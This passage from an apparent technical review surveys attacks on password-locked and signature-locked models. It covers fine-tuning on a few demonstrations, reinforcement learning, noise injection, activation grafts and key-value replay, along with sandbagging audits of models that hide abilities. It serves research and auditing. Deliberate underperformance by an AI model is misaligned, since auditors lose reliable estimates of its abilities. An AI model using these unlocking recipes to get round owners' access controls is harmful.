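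To stop this attack, the final version gives every picture x its own signature g(x), computed by a separate network g. The signed picture is 0.9x + 0.1g(x). The owner keeps g on its own server and signs pictures on request, so a thief who copies the image model from a customer doesn't get g. The search for a single pattern then gave Abuse Rates of 0% for sharpening and filling in and 0.04% for deblurring. Training a substitute for g for 200 steps also failed to stop the model's warnings.

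None of these attacks changed the image model's own weights. When Qin and colleagues fine-tuned those weights on the sharpening task, using 256 image pairs per step, the protection was gone by step 50. They also trained a randomly initialised model the same way. In the table, FID (lower is better) compares the overall statistics of the restored pictures with those of real ones, and PSNR (higher is better) measures how closely each restoration matches the correct picture. An authorised user of the locked model gets an FID of 28.25 and a PSNR of 30.72.

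| Steps | Stolen model: Abuse Rate | FID | PSNR | New model: Abuse Rate | FID | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 378.82 | 5.86 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 0% | 375.49 | 5.91 | 100% | 97.83 | 23.57 |
| 50 | 100% | 75.17 | 26.27 | 100% | 22.44 | 31.33 |
| 100 | 100% | 45.15 | 30.33 | 100% | 24.58 | 31.93 |
| 150 | 100% | 27.37 | 31.30 | 100% | 25.09 | 32.12 |
| 200 | 100% | 22.50 | 31.72 | 100% | 25.19 | 32.21 |

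A high Abuse Rate is easy to achieve. The new model scored 100% after a single training step, probably because the input is already a rough version of the answer, so a network that changes it very little passes. A score of 100% means that the warning image has gone, but the restorations may still be poor. At step 50, the stolen model's restorations were far worse than an authorised user's. By step 200, they were better than the authorised user's on both measures in the table, which makes R slightly more than 1 (1.04 by PSNR). The lock had reduced the model's quality, and fine-tuning recovered part of the loss.

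Qin and colleagues say that the model trained from scratch "always performs better" than the stolen one. This is almost true, but at step 200 the stolen model had the better FID, though it was behind on PSNR and structural similarity. The stolen model was still improving quickly when the test stopped, while the FID of the model trained from scratch had got slightly worse since step 50, so a longer run might have favoured the stolen model.

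In this test, the thief got past the lock but gained no clear advantage in quality over someone who trained a new model from scratch. The lock was partly responsible, because for the first 150 steps the locked weights were a worse starting point than random ones. But much of the result comes from how easy the task was. The new model overtook the locked model's authorised quality within 50 steps, and even an unlocked copy, with an FID of 22.05 and a PSNR of 32.48, would have given the thief only slightly better pictures than 200 steps of training from scratch.

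### Whether a thief can afford to fine-tune

Qin and colleagues respond to the fine-tuning result by assuming that infringers may lack the resources for it, and that those who have them would do better to train their own model. The first assumption fits poorly with their other tests. In those, the thief who searches for a fixed signature has 10,000 image pairs and enough computing power for 100 steps of 256 pairs each, and the thief who trains a substitute signature network has enough for 200 such steps. Each step runs the images through the full image model and traces the errors back through it. Fine-tuning needs more memory, but 50 steps should take roughly as long as 50 steps of those attacks.

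Their timings also allow a rough estimate of how long the training would take. One pass of 16 pictures through the model took 0.93 seconds on an RTX 3090, a graphics card made for gaming PCs. A training step usually takes about three times as long as a forward pass, so a step with 256 pictures would take about 45 seconds. Fifty steps would then take less than 40 minutes and 200 steps about two and a half hours, though fitting the training into the card's memory could slow it down. On the same estimate, the model's full training of 3,000 steps would take a day and a half. None of these times would deter an attacker who had already broken into a customer's server.

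The advice to train a new model instead is sound for this sharpening task, but it depends on training from scratch taking little compute. Qin and colleagues also tested their idea on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, much more general models that generate images from text. The signature there is a secret phrase in the prompt. For version 1.4, FID was 50.62 with the phrase and 284.26 without it, and the Abuse Rate was 3.3%. Nobody could train such a model from scratch in 200 steps, so removing its lock by fine-tuning could save a thief far more compute, but Qin and colleagues report no fine-tuning attack on it. The phrase is also the same for every request, like the patch of noise that their thief recovered in 100 steps.

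## Language models locked by a password and retrained without it

Few thieves could train a large language model from scratch. Greenblatt and colleagues tested how much further training it takes to break a password lock on such a model. They locked models of about seven billion parameters on four kinds of task, and training on one good answer often recovered most of the hidden ability.

### The locking recipe

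The researchers train the model on problems paired with answers. Each problem x appears in two forms:

x → weak answer

password + x + password → strong answer

The weak answers come from a small Pythia model, which the researchers first trained to imitate the strong answers as well as it could. Without that step, Pythia often made no real attempt at the problem.

The password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" To keep the model from learning to give strong answers after any odd sentence, the researchers added a wrong password to 80% of the prompts that received weak answers. The wrong passwords included chess openings, scraps of web pages and remarks about swordfish. Changing the real password barely affected the results.

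| Task | Problems | Model to be locked | Source of strong answers | Source of weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | The same model, trained on GPT-4's solutions | Pythia-1B |
| Maths with written working | 12,500 | DeepSeek-7B-Math | The same model, unchanged | Pythia-1B |
| Explaining what is wrong with code | 3,726 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | The same model after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Pythia-1B |
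| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | The answer key | Pythia-7B |

MMLU covers 57 subjects, from virology to European history. The MMLU prompts included one example question with the correct answer, so the model learned to keep answering badly even after seeing a correct answer.

The researchers split each set of problems into four parts, using 10% to train the weak model, 40% to lock the strong one, 30% for the attacks and 20% for the final test. The attacks therefore trained the locked model on problems that had not been used to lock it, and the final test used problems from neither stage.

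### Training on good answers

For coding and maths, the demonstrations were GPT-4's solutions. On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, one of the researchers, said in a talk titled *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* that eight maths examples restored most of the locked performance. MMLU required a few hundred examples.

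These attacks also take little computing power. Each fine-tuning run on a long-answer task took about an hour on one H100, a graphics processor common in data centres. The model went over a single demonstration 256, 512 or 1,024 times, or over each of 128 demonstrations two, four or eight times. The total amount of training was therefore the same, and the extra demonstrations added only variety.

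Greenblatt and colleagues chose the number of training passes that gave the best average test score, which slightly overstates how well the attack works. A real attacker would need their own held-out questions to make that choice.

With enough good demonstrations, scores came close to the ceiling on every task except explaining faulty code. The authorised model had learned that skill through reinforcement learning, and the reference explanations used in the attack were probably hard for it to imitate. Training on the authorised model's own explanations instead brought the score very close to the ceiling. This is a risk for an owner whose customers publish the model's answers, because those answers are ideal demonstrations.

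Using a less obvious credential didn't make the lock harder to remove. In one experiment, the model solved maths problems well in English but badly when the problem was in Spanish with the formulas typed in plain characters. It had never seen a correct answer in the Spanish format during locking, yet fine-tuning on a few examples was enough to make it answer correctly in that format. The choice of weak model also mattered little, though fine-tuning needed slightly more data when the locked model produced noise instead of weak answers.

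GPT-4 could solve all the coding problems in the experiment, so an attacker with access to GPT-4 may have little use for a locked model that solves the same problems. The attack is much more useful if demonstrations on problems that other models or people can solve also unlock the model's ability to solve problems they can't.

### Other subjects and other passwords

To test how far an attack generalises, the researchers grouped maths problems by topic and, separately, by difficulty, then trained the locked model on 512 demonstrations from one group and tested it on the others. Training on one group unlocked the others as effectively as training on a mixture. When they locked a single model on both coding and maths, training on demonstrations from one improved its performance on the other.

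Results on MMLU were less consistent. The researchers sorted its subjects into four groups: science and engineering, biology and medicine, law and business, and everything else. Training on one group usually raised scores on the others about as much as training on all of them, but the effect varied by group.

Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to separate the groups by giving each its own password. The model learned to give weak answers when the password belonged to the wrong group. This made the lock worse in both directions, as already noted, and demonstrations from one group, even just a few, still unlocked the others about as well. They suggest that answering truthfully in general remains a more natural category for the model than answering truthfully in biology.

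A model's owner might want to sell access to its medical and legal abilities separately, each with its own password. A customer who had bought one could probably collect the model's good answers in that subject, fine-tune the model on them and unlock the other subject without paying for it.

The researchers also tried leaving one group out of the locking data, which might have given an attacker an easier place to start. The model still gave weak answers in that group, and demonstrations from it were no more effective than those from a group the lock covered. Training on an omitted subject takes about as many examples as the ordinary attack.

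Results for larger models are more mixed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team hide abilities in some of a set of models and another team try to identify those models. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and for most of these tests, a single demonstration raised its scores on the others. Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges. Demonstrations from other tests barely changed its hacking score, but one hacking demonstration raised it by about 35 percentage points.

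The two studies are compatible. Greenblatt and colleagues locked every group of tasks they tested, so training on any one of them meant training against the lock. Oak was already performing at its full ability on most other tests, so training on demonstrations from those tests would do little to change how it handled hacking. A narrow lock may therefore survive fine-tuning on unrelated material, but an attacker who knows which ability they want can train on that ability directly.

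### Demonstrations from a weaker model

Good demonstrations may be unavailable if the locked model is better than every other source of answers. To simulate this, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, which was better than the weak model but much worse than the strong one. The fine-tuned models did better than Llama-7B but often remained far below their authorised scores, and adding more demonstrations did not close the gap.

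The retrained models probably outperformed Llama-7B because its mistakes were hard to copy exactly. A model learning from a mixture of right and wrong answers may reproduce the right ones more easily. Burns and colleagues found the same kind of gain in their work on weak teachers.

The researchers also checked whether the model's score briefly rose above its final level during training, which would let an attacker stop early and keep the better version. They found this only in maths with Llama-7B's answers, and the effect was small. An owner could reduce it further by adding a second password that unlocks answers of middling quality. In models with this second password, fine-tuning on middling answers led more quickly and more exactly to middling performance.

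This limits what an auditor can conclude. Greenblatt and colleagues point to Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, in which the company looked for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If Claude 3 had been hiding abilities beyond its predecessor's, that training might have uncovered only part of them.

### Reinforcement learning

An attacker without good demonstrations can still try reinforcement learning. The researchers scored each attempt 1 if correct and 0 if not, and gave the model no other help.

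One method the researchers used was expert iteration. In each round, the model attempts 640 problems once each, and a program keeps the 64 highest-scoring attempts, breaking ties at random. The model then trains on those 64 as if they were demonstrations. If some of them are correct, the model should produce more correct answers to learn from in the next round. The researchers ran 50 rounds, or 32,000 attempts in all.

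The locked model's starting accuracy matters because it determines how many right answers go into the training set. A model that solves 10% of the problems produces about 64 right answers per round, enough to fill the set. If it solves 1%, it produces about six, and the program fills the other 58 places with wrong answers. If it solves none, it trains only on its own wrong answers.

The researchers also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the model two of its own attempts at a problem and trains it to favour the better one. A pair is useless if both attempts are right or both are wrong. If the model has a chance p of solving each problem, the share of useful pairs is 2p(1 − p). With 1,100 problems, that is about 462 pairs when p is 30% but about 22 when p is 1%. Real problems differ in difficulty, which lowers these numbers because the model tends to get both attempts right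 on easy problems and both wrong on hard ones.

Expert iteration and repeated rounds of DPO recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining faulty code, provided the weak model being imitated was good enough. They did much worse in maths when the model was locked to imitate Pythia-1B, because the locked model rarely found a correct solution. Krasheninnikov describes the same maths model locked to imitate Pythia models of three sizes, from about 400 million to seven billion parameters. Reinforcement learning worked well when the locked model's answers were relatively good, but poorly when they left too little to reinforce.

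The idea of a password lock goes back to smaller experiments in 2023. Small Pythia models added up short lists of numbers correctly but needed a password to get long lists right. Here too, reinforcement learning barely raised their accuracy on long lists without the password.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to produce noise without the password. Reinforcement learning failed to unlock these models, as expected, although one scored slightly above chance after a single round of DPO. The team had first tried noise in which every possible next word was equally likely, but this worked poorly because the model always chose its most likely word in the tests. If the right word remained even slightly more likely than the others, the model gave the right answer. The team switched to noise in which some words were consistently more likely than others, which hid these small differences.

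An owner can make reinforcement learning harder for an attacker by making the locked model's answers worse. But this doesn't suit an owner who wants to give the public a useful basic model, because such a model will sometimes succeed, and an attacker can build on those successes. A large model that can't do simple sums may also make an auditor suspicious.

Weak demonstrations and reinforcement learning work better together. The researchers fine-tuned locked models on a few answers from Pythia-7B, then switched to reinforcement learning. This often reached high scores in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone, probably because even mediocre demonstrations make the model's correct answers less rare. Switching worked best before the model's score on the demonstration task stopped improving, perhaps because imitating Pythia-7B for long makes the model's attempts too similar to one another.

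A reinforcement learning run took about three hours on one H100 GPU, so computing power is not a serious obstacle to any of these attacks. A reliable way to grade answers is harder to get. A program can grade code, but an attacker who wants good legal advice or a new research plan would need a person or another model to judge each attempt.

### Locked from the start of training

All of these models learned their skills before anyone locked them. Fine-tuning may change a model only superficially. If so, the attacks could be undoing just that superficial change, and a lock present from the start of training might resist them much better.

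Greenblatt and colleagues couldn't afford to train seven-billion-parameter models from scratch, so they used models of 18 million parameters and a made-up task. The task used 32 simple functions, each of which turned a list of four digits into another list of four digits. A problem gave two functions and a starting list, and the model had to write the result after each function. For example, the first function might turn 1 6 1 8 into 0 9 0 7, and the second might turn that into 0 0 7 9. Strong answers applied every function correctly, while weak answers left the digits unchanged for 16 of the 32 functions.

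Some models were trained on both kinds of answer from the start, with a one-word password marking the strong ones. Others first learned to apply every function correctly and were locked afterwards. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock to the same level. Among those locked afterwards, more locking data made the lock harder to undo.

Training on weak answers also slightly loosened the lock in some of the models locked afterwards, but not in those locked from the start. Greenblatt and colleagues call this result preliminary.

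Needing two to four times as many demonstrations would not protect much if the original number was one or eight. The factor could be different in a large model, which learns far more than 32 functions, many of them from overlapping material. But even the models locked from the start eventually unlocked with a small number of demonstrations.

### Why one demonstration probably restores the ability

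If a model improves across hundreds of different programming problems after training on a solution to one, it must already have had most of what it needed, because one solution doesn't explain how to solve the rest. The demonstration only shows the model which way of answering to use.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, make this argument precise by counting bits. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of p, the answer carries −log₂ p bits of surprise. A four-option question on which the model is guessing evenly carries 2 bits, because −log₂ ¼ = 2. Their measure of what a model learns from n examples is

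EDL = total surprise of the n answers, each measured just before the model learns from it − n × average surprise of a new answer after training

If the training answers are random, the model may memorise them, but new answers remain just as surprising and excess description length (EDL) is about zero. If the answers teach the model something general, new ones become less surprising and EDL rises.

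A single example can change a model's behaviour a great deal even if it contains very little information. Suppose a learner is choosing among m equally likely rules and sees an example that fits only one of them. Its uncertainty falls by log₂ m bits. A password-locked model has roughly two ways of answering, weak and strong, so choosing between them takes about one bit. But one bit isn't enough to teach the model to answer the strong way if it never learned how.

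Experiments on ordinary models support this. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, found that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about two sentences of plain text. That is too little to describe a skill such as mathematics, but enough to bring out one the model already has.

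The procedure for making the locks also provides a rough control. Pythia-1B, which supplied the weak answers, was first trained on the strong model's solutions to about 384 coding problems, a tenth of the set. It still coded poorly afterwards, while one demonstration recovered most of the locked DeepSeek model's ability. The comparison is uneven because Pythia-1B is much smaller and started with less knowledge, but it shows that training on a few hundred good solutions doesn't make every model good at coding.

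One demonstration can teach an entire task if the task is narrow enough. When Taylor and colleagues trained unlocked models on one winning game of noughts and crosses, most then won nearly every game. Their opponent always played the same way, so the models could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. Good performance after training on one example is therefore evidence of a hidden ability only if the test questions are varied, as the coding and maths problems were.

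A sudden improvement also doesn't show that a lock was hiding the ability. One demonstration raised an unlocked model's score by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, presumably because the model hadn't been answering as well as it could. On the hacking challenges, one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 points, while its password added only 13. R is therefore about 2.7, and at least 22 of the 35 points came from something other than removing the lock. An auditor who counted all 35 points as hidden ability would have greatly overestimated it.

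### Several hundred examples

The argument is weaker for MMLU because a few hundred answers could teach a model something. The answer letters for 500 questions carry at most about 1,000 bits if the model starts by guessing evenly. That isn't much, but the questions also cover a wide range of material. Donoway and colleagues describe a simple case in which a learner must see every one of n topics before it can do well. If it draws topics at random, it needs about n × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n) examples on average, or about 264 for MMLU's 57 subjects if all subjects are equally common. A few hundred examples are therefore enough to include nearly every subject in the test.

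Krasheninnikov points out that MMLU's short answers explain some of the extra data it needed, because each one gives the model only a single word to learn from. But they can't explain all of it. If the strong way of answering is right 60% of the time and the weak way 30%, each correct answer doubles the odds of the strong way over the weak way. After ten correct answers, the strong way is about 1,000 times as likely, so an ideal learner would need only about ten examples to tell which way to answer. Ordinary training is much less efficient, partly because a model can memorise ten answer letters without changing how it answers anything else.

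Two other results suggest that most of the MMLU recovery was still restoration. Training on one group of subjects usually improved the others, which is hard to explain if the model was learning the subjects from the examples. Also, Pythia-7B, which is about the size of Mistral-7B, had trained on roughly 1,500 correct MMLU answers before the researchers used it as the weak model. If a few hundred answers could teach the material to any model of that size, Pythia-7B would have been too good to serve as the weak model.

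But Pythia-7B had learned less than Mistral-7B from its original training, which could be why it was slower to learn. A better control would be a model that was as capable as Mistral-7B in general but had never learned the tested material, though it would be difficult to build. Without one, it is reasonable to think that the attack on MMLU mostly restored knowledge, but some of the recovered points may not reflect restored knowledge.

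### Limits of the experiments

Greenblatt and colleagues think their locks may be easier to undo than hidden abilities that arise in other ways. The strong models had already been trained on most of the tasks, which may have kept good answers easy to elicit after locking. A model never trained specifically on its hidden ability might need many more demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning may also have had an unusually favourable start. The weak model had trained on the strong model's answers, so even its failures had roughly the right form, and some of its attempts succeeded. With a real model that was hiding an ability, an attacker or auditor might find no partial successes to reinforce.

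Taylor and colleagues similarly warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. In their study, one correct demonstration fully unlocked both locked models on the task it demonstrated. They report that fine-tuning on a few examples also worked in an earlier paper, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a new way to train password-locked models.

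Tan and colleagues restored locked abilities without retraining, by editing the model's activations. Greenblatt and colleagues concentrated on fine-tuning and made no special effort to protect their locks against jailbreaks. They consider their models poorly suited to testing prompt-only attacks, because a successful prompt might only show that the lock was badly made.

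## Opening password locks by editing activations and weights

An attacker who holds a locked model's weights can try to alter the trace that the password leaves in its activations, instead of training the model on good answers. This looked unpromising in 2025, when *The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared ways of drawing out hidden abilities. Fine-tuning worked on their locked models, but activation steering did not. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations as it runs, to push it towards some behaviour. Prompting worked in some cases, but only fine-tuning drew out a hidden ability to write code. The paper recommended fine-tuning wherever possible.

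Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, had tried a blunter edit, adding random noise to the weights. Noise normally makes a model worse. Their idea was that a habit of answering badly might be more fragile than the ability it hides, so the right amount of noise could break the habit first. They tried 100 noise levels in each of five trials and compared the best score with the score before any noise:

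improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

A password-locked DeepSeek maths model had a ratio of 5.0 on grade-school word problems. A password-locked Mistral model had a ratio of 3.12 on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. When the researchers supplied the password, leaving nothing to unlock, the ratios were 1.00 and 1.01.

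These ratios don't show how much of the gap to the authorised score the noise closed. A rise from 4% to 20% gives a ratio of 5 even if the authorised score is 80%. Choosing the best of 500 noisy copies also raises the ratio partly through luck, and a low starting score inflates it further. Phi-3-medium, under a prompt telling it to answer badly, had a ratio of 10.3 on science questions that mostly had four options. Its score must have started below 10%, so random guessing would have given a ratio of about 2.5 or more.

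### Setting a single coordinate

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, August 2026) challenged the conclusion about steering. Its method works on the residual stream, a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token (a word or part of a word). Every layer reads this list and adds to it.

They run the locked model on about 40 questions, once with the password and once without, and record the residual stream at the end of each prompt. The difference between the two averages gives a direction v:

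v = (h_on − h_off) / |h_on − h_off|

For any residual stream h, the number s = h · v (multiply matching entries and add up the results) gives its position along that direction. The edit, which they call a reference graft, moves this position to t, the average position when the password is present, and leaves the rest of the list unchanged:

h′ = h + (t − s)v

With the graft in place, the model answers without the password. Because t is the same for every question, the edit carries no information about which answer is right.

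In Le and colleagues' locked Qwen2.5-1.5B, the position averages −28 without the password and +68 with it, a distance of 96. As they moved it from the first value to the second, accuracy stayed low at first, then rose steeply around 61% of the way along, at about −28 + 0.61 × 96 = +31, and levelled off. A common edit removes the direction by setting the position to zero. Zero is only 28/96, or 29%, of the way along, so the model stays mostly locked. Steering can also fall short. For example, adding 40 moves the average from −28 to +12, still well below +31. The graft avoids this problem because it sets the position to a measured value instead of shifting it by a guessed amount.

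A search selects up to five layers for the graft, one at a time, each time adding the layer that brings the model's answer probabilities closest to those it gives with the password.

On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the graft recovered 94–101% of the gap on grade-school science questions, about as much as fine-tuning (90–103%). Grafting along a random direction recovered 0–1%, so merely disturbing the model doesn't explain the result. Setting the position to zero recovered 6–101%, partly because the unlocked position lies near zero in some models and far from it in others. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the graft needed only two questions recorded both ways to recover 97% of the gap, and five to recover 100%.

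Le and colleagues then ran the same procedure on the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had published. It recovered 99% of the gap on one version of Mistral-7B and 94% on another, but only 44% on Gemma-2-9B. The conclusion against steering was therefore too broad for multiple-choice questions, although a graft does not always recover most of the gap.

These locks are probably easier to open this way than the ones Greenblatt and colleagues built. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 98 percentage points lower without its password, so it got at most 2% of questions right, when guessing would get about 25%. A model can only be wrong that reliably by working out the right answer and avoiding it, so the edit only has to reverse the avoidance. The models Greenblatt and colleagues locked learned to imitate a weaker model, and may never compute the good answer.

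### Mixed results on code

For code, Le and colleagues followed the Greenblatt study's method, using short Python problems and a weak model with 1.1 billion parameters. They recorded activations while the model read finished solutions, then applied the graft at every position as it wrote. The table gives the gap in percentage points and the share of that gap each edit recovered. The last column shows how much the graft lowered the model's score when it had the password, which is a sign of damage.

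| Model | Gap | Reference graft | Position set to zero | Loss with password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 39 | 99% | 92% | 1 point |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58 | 92% | 51% | 4 points |
| CodeLlama-7B | 24 | 105% | 95% | none |
| Qwen3-4B | 44 | 39% | 19% | 22 points |

The graft worked well on the three models specialised for code. On Qwen3-4B, a general model, it recovered little and did considerable damage. A single run on another coding model, StarCoder2-7B, recovered 82% but lowered the score with the password by 12 points. Le and colleagues built all of these locks themselves and did not test the code models from *The Elicitation Game*, so fine-tuning remains the only method known to open those. They also leave open whether a graft would work on a harder code lock, since removing the direction alone was nearly enough on two of the models.

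### Why only some layers work

The same three researchers proposed an explanation of why a graft works at one layer and fails at another. In the account that Tan and colleagues give, early layers check the prompt for the password and write the result onto the direction v. A later layer reads that position, settles on an answer and records it elsewhere in the residual stream. They compare the position to a sticky note in the margin of an exam sheet. Wiping the note changes the answer only after the last layer has written on it and before the model has copied its choice onto the page. In symbols, a single graft at layer ℓ should work if

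last write ≤ ℓ ≤ first commitment to an answer.

A graft fails before this window because a later layer writes the locked value again, and after it because the model no longer uses that position.

The 33 test runs used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Fifteen runs used password locks, 15 used reinforcement learning to make the model fail whenever it was told in the prompt that it was under evaluation, and three simply instructed the model to answer badly. A graft at one layer recovered at least 70% of the gap in 28 of the 33 runs, with a median of 96%. It did so in 12 of the 15 password-lock runs.

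In one Llama lock, the writing was strongest at layer 15 and the model committed to an answer near layer 22. A single graft at any layer from 11 to 19 worked. In one of the Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning, the writing continued until layer 26, although the model had begun to commit at about layer 24. Because the two overlapped, the best single graft recovered 44%, but grafting all the later layers together recovered 95%. In one Mistral lock, both processes were spread over about fifteen layers, and grafting all of them recovered only 16%. In two Qwen password locks, however, grafting more layers recovered less. A single graft recovered nearly everything, while grafting the whole band of layers recovered 44% and 57%.

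The published runs support the claim about writing strength much better than the claim about the commitment point. The layer where the writing was strongest predicted the best layer for a graft well, with a correlation of 0.84. But for the three Mistral password locks that a single graft opened, Tan and colleagues estimated that the model first committed to an answer at layer 16 or 19. The successful grafts were at layers 27 to 30, where they should have failed under the rule. Tan and colleagues estimated the commitment point from how suddenly the activations for questions with the same answer became more alike, and this method may pick out the wrong layer. An attacker doesn't need the theory to be right, because trying a graft at each of about 30 layers takes little compute.

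### Circuit breaking

Hofstätter and colleagues also built a tougher lock, using a method called circuit breaking. Tan and colleagues made their version in two stages. They began with an ordinary password lock, then trained the model again so that without the password its activations pointed away from their former direction throughout the middle half of its layers. With the password, the training held the activations where they were. If h is the new residual stream and h₀ the old one, the training minimises

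α × average of max(0, cos(h, h₀)) without the password + average of |h − h₀|² with it.

The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point the same way. The first term reaches zero when the new activations are at right angles to the old ones or point in the opposite direction. The constant α sets the strength of the training.

A single graft fails on circuit-broken models because every layer in the middle band rewrites the whole residual stream. Correcting one position at one layer leaves the other values wrong, and the next layer rewrites them all. In 15 runs on these models, no single graft reached 70% recovery, and each model's median recovery was between 1% and 5%.

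More elaborate fixed edits did no better. Le and colleagues fitted a map that turned the locked activations into something close to the unlocked ones. It matched the position along the lock's direction almost exactly but recovered no more than 2%. The ability was still intact, since removing the added circuit-breaking weights brought back the ordinary lock. An owner would merge those weights into the rest before releasing the model, so that an attacker couldn't simply remove them.

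Circuit breaking can also worsen the model's performance for authorised users. In two of the 15 runs, the model scored 59% and 67% with its password, compared with at least 84% in the other 13. Tan and colleagues had to choose α separately for each model, because a push strong enough to break the locked behaviour could also destroy the authorised behaviour if it went too far.

Le and colleagues tested the graft on a circuit-broken model published by Hofstätter and colleagues. The graft seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they measured only the probabilities of the answer letters. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and coherent recovery was about 35%. The grafted model's text stayed fully coherent on Hofstätter and colleagues' ordinary locks.

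### Replaying the password

Tan and colleagues did open the circuit-broken locks with another edit, which they call a context graft. When a language model processes a prompt, it computes two lists of numbers for each token at every layer, a key and a value. The keys determine how much each later token draws on the earlier ones, and the values supply the information it draws. The researchers ran the model once on the password, saved its keys and values, and inserted them whenever the model processed a question without the password. This restored the full ability in all 30 password-locked models, including the 15 circuit-broken ones.

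Inserting the password's recorded keys and values gives the question's tokens exactly the information they would have received if the password had come before them, so the model must give the same answers, apart from rounding effects. Tan and colleagues prove this formally, and in practice 98–100% of the answers matched. This is not a useful attack on access control, because an attacker who can record the password's keys and values could have typed the password.

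The results with wrong passwords are more worrying for an owner. The real password was the word DEPLOYMENT with a four-digit number, between vertical bars. Keys and values from the same word with a different number, or from an unrelated word and number between bars, opened the locks just as well. Leaving out the bars lowered recovery to 60–70%, and the first few tokens of the password recovered part of the ability.

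By the same proof, replaying a wrong password is equivalent to typing it. Anyone could therefore have opened these locks by typing a made-up string of roughly the right form, without editing activations. The likely cause is that the training data included questions with the right password and questions with no password, but none that paired a wrong password with a wrong answer. Training therefore did not require the model to distinguish the right password from similar strings. The locks in the Greenblatt study, which did train on wrong passwords, would probably be stricter. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), altered spellings and some wrong passwords also reopened another kind of password lock.

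### Edits that don't need the credential

The reference graft uses the password at every stage. The direction v and the target t both come from recordings made with the password present, and the search for the best layers compares the model's answers with those it gives when unlocked. This is reasonable for studying how a lock works, but the results don't show that a thief without the password could do the same. Setting the position along v to zero requires no target, but the attacker still needs to know v.

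Le, Tan and Williams-King also tried other ways of finding a direction, in two separate studies. The table shows how much of the gap a graft recovered with each method on fine-tuned locks. The figure for correct answers also covers three models locked by a prompt.

| Where the direction comes from | Is this lock's password needed? | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of this lock with and without its password | Yes | 94–101% |
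| The same kind of recordings from a separately trained lock | No | 48–76% |
| Forty questions with their correct answers | No | About 92% |
| The model's sensitivity to small changes, measured on harmless questions | No | About 28% |
| Prompts telling a model to answer well or badly | No | About 0% |

The last row rules out the easiest method, which is to prompt a model to do its best and then its worst and record the difference in its activations. Anyone can do this, but the resulting direction is almost perpendicular to the one a password lock uses. Le and colleagues found the same in four models. Training a lock and prompting a model to fail evidently suppress the ability in different ways.

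Measuring how the locked model's answers respond to small changes in its activations did only slightly better. Le and colleagues found the direction using school science questions, then tested it on hazardous-knowledge questions, which gave the 28% in the table. If the lock made the model pick wrong answers, random guessing alone could account for most of this. But the direction did better than a random one of matched strength, so it probably contained some real information.

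Borrowing a direction from another lock is a more practical threat. An attacker could use harmless questions and their own password to lock a copy of the same public model, then extract the direction. Le and colleagues trained their locks with 160–240 questions, mostly on a workstation with two gaming graphics cards. Within one lock, a direction learned from school science unlocked hazardous-biology questions about as well as one learned from biology, so the subject hardly matters. But the attack is only worthwhile if the owner's model has knowledge that the public model lacks, and the owner's training might then have changed the direction. Le and colleagues did not test that case.

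*Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, September 2026) describes the strongest method that doesn't need a password. The method uses multiple-choice questions with known answers to find a single vector x that, when added to the residual stream at one layer, ranks the correct answer first on every question. The model gives each option a numerical score. The target scores are the same as the model's for the wrong options, and the target for the correct option is 5 points above the highest of them.

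They find x in small steps. At each step, they calculate a table J of how much every score would change if each number in the residual stream changed slightly, then choose a movement dx that satisfies

J dx = the desired change in the scores.

Forty questions with four options each give 160 equations. Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, so infinitely many vectors solve them. The smallest of these hits every target exactly. A vector that keeps only the five directions to which the scores respond most strongly misses some targets, but it did better on new questions in 16 of 18 comparisons, presumably because part of the exact solution fits peculiarities of the 40 examples. The five-direction vector gives the direction for a graft.

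With 40 answers, average accuracy over six locked models rose from 5% to 85%, closing about 0.92 of the gap to the unlocked models' 92%. Three of the six had a password lock and three had a prompt telling them to fail. Forty answer letters carry at most 80 bits, far too little to teach a model school science, so nearly all of the gain must be restored ability. The direction found with the answers was almost at right angles to the one found with the password, yet it opened two password locks that the password's direction had failed to open. Several different edits can therefore open the same lock, and an owner can't protect a model by blocking one known direction.

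However, the method from Tan and colleagues adds little for a thief, because it needs the weights and a set of correct answers, which are already enough for fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning with the same 40 answers reached 88%. The vector is much smaller, at 3,584 numbers against about 10 million for the LoRA adapter, and it leaves the weights unchanged. These advantages are useful to a researcher who wants to locate a lock, but an attacker still needs correct answers.

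### Switching off attention heads

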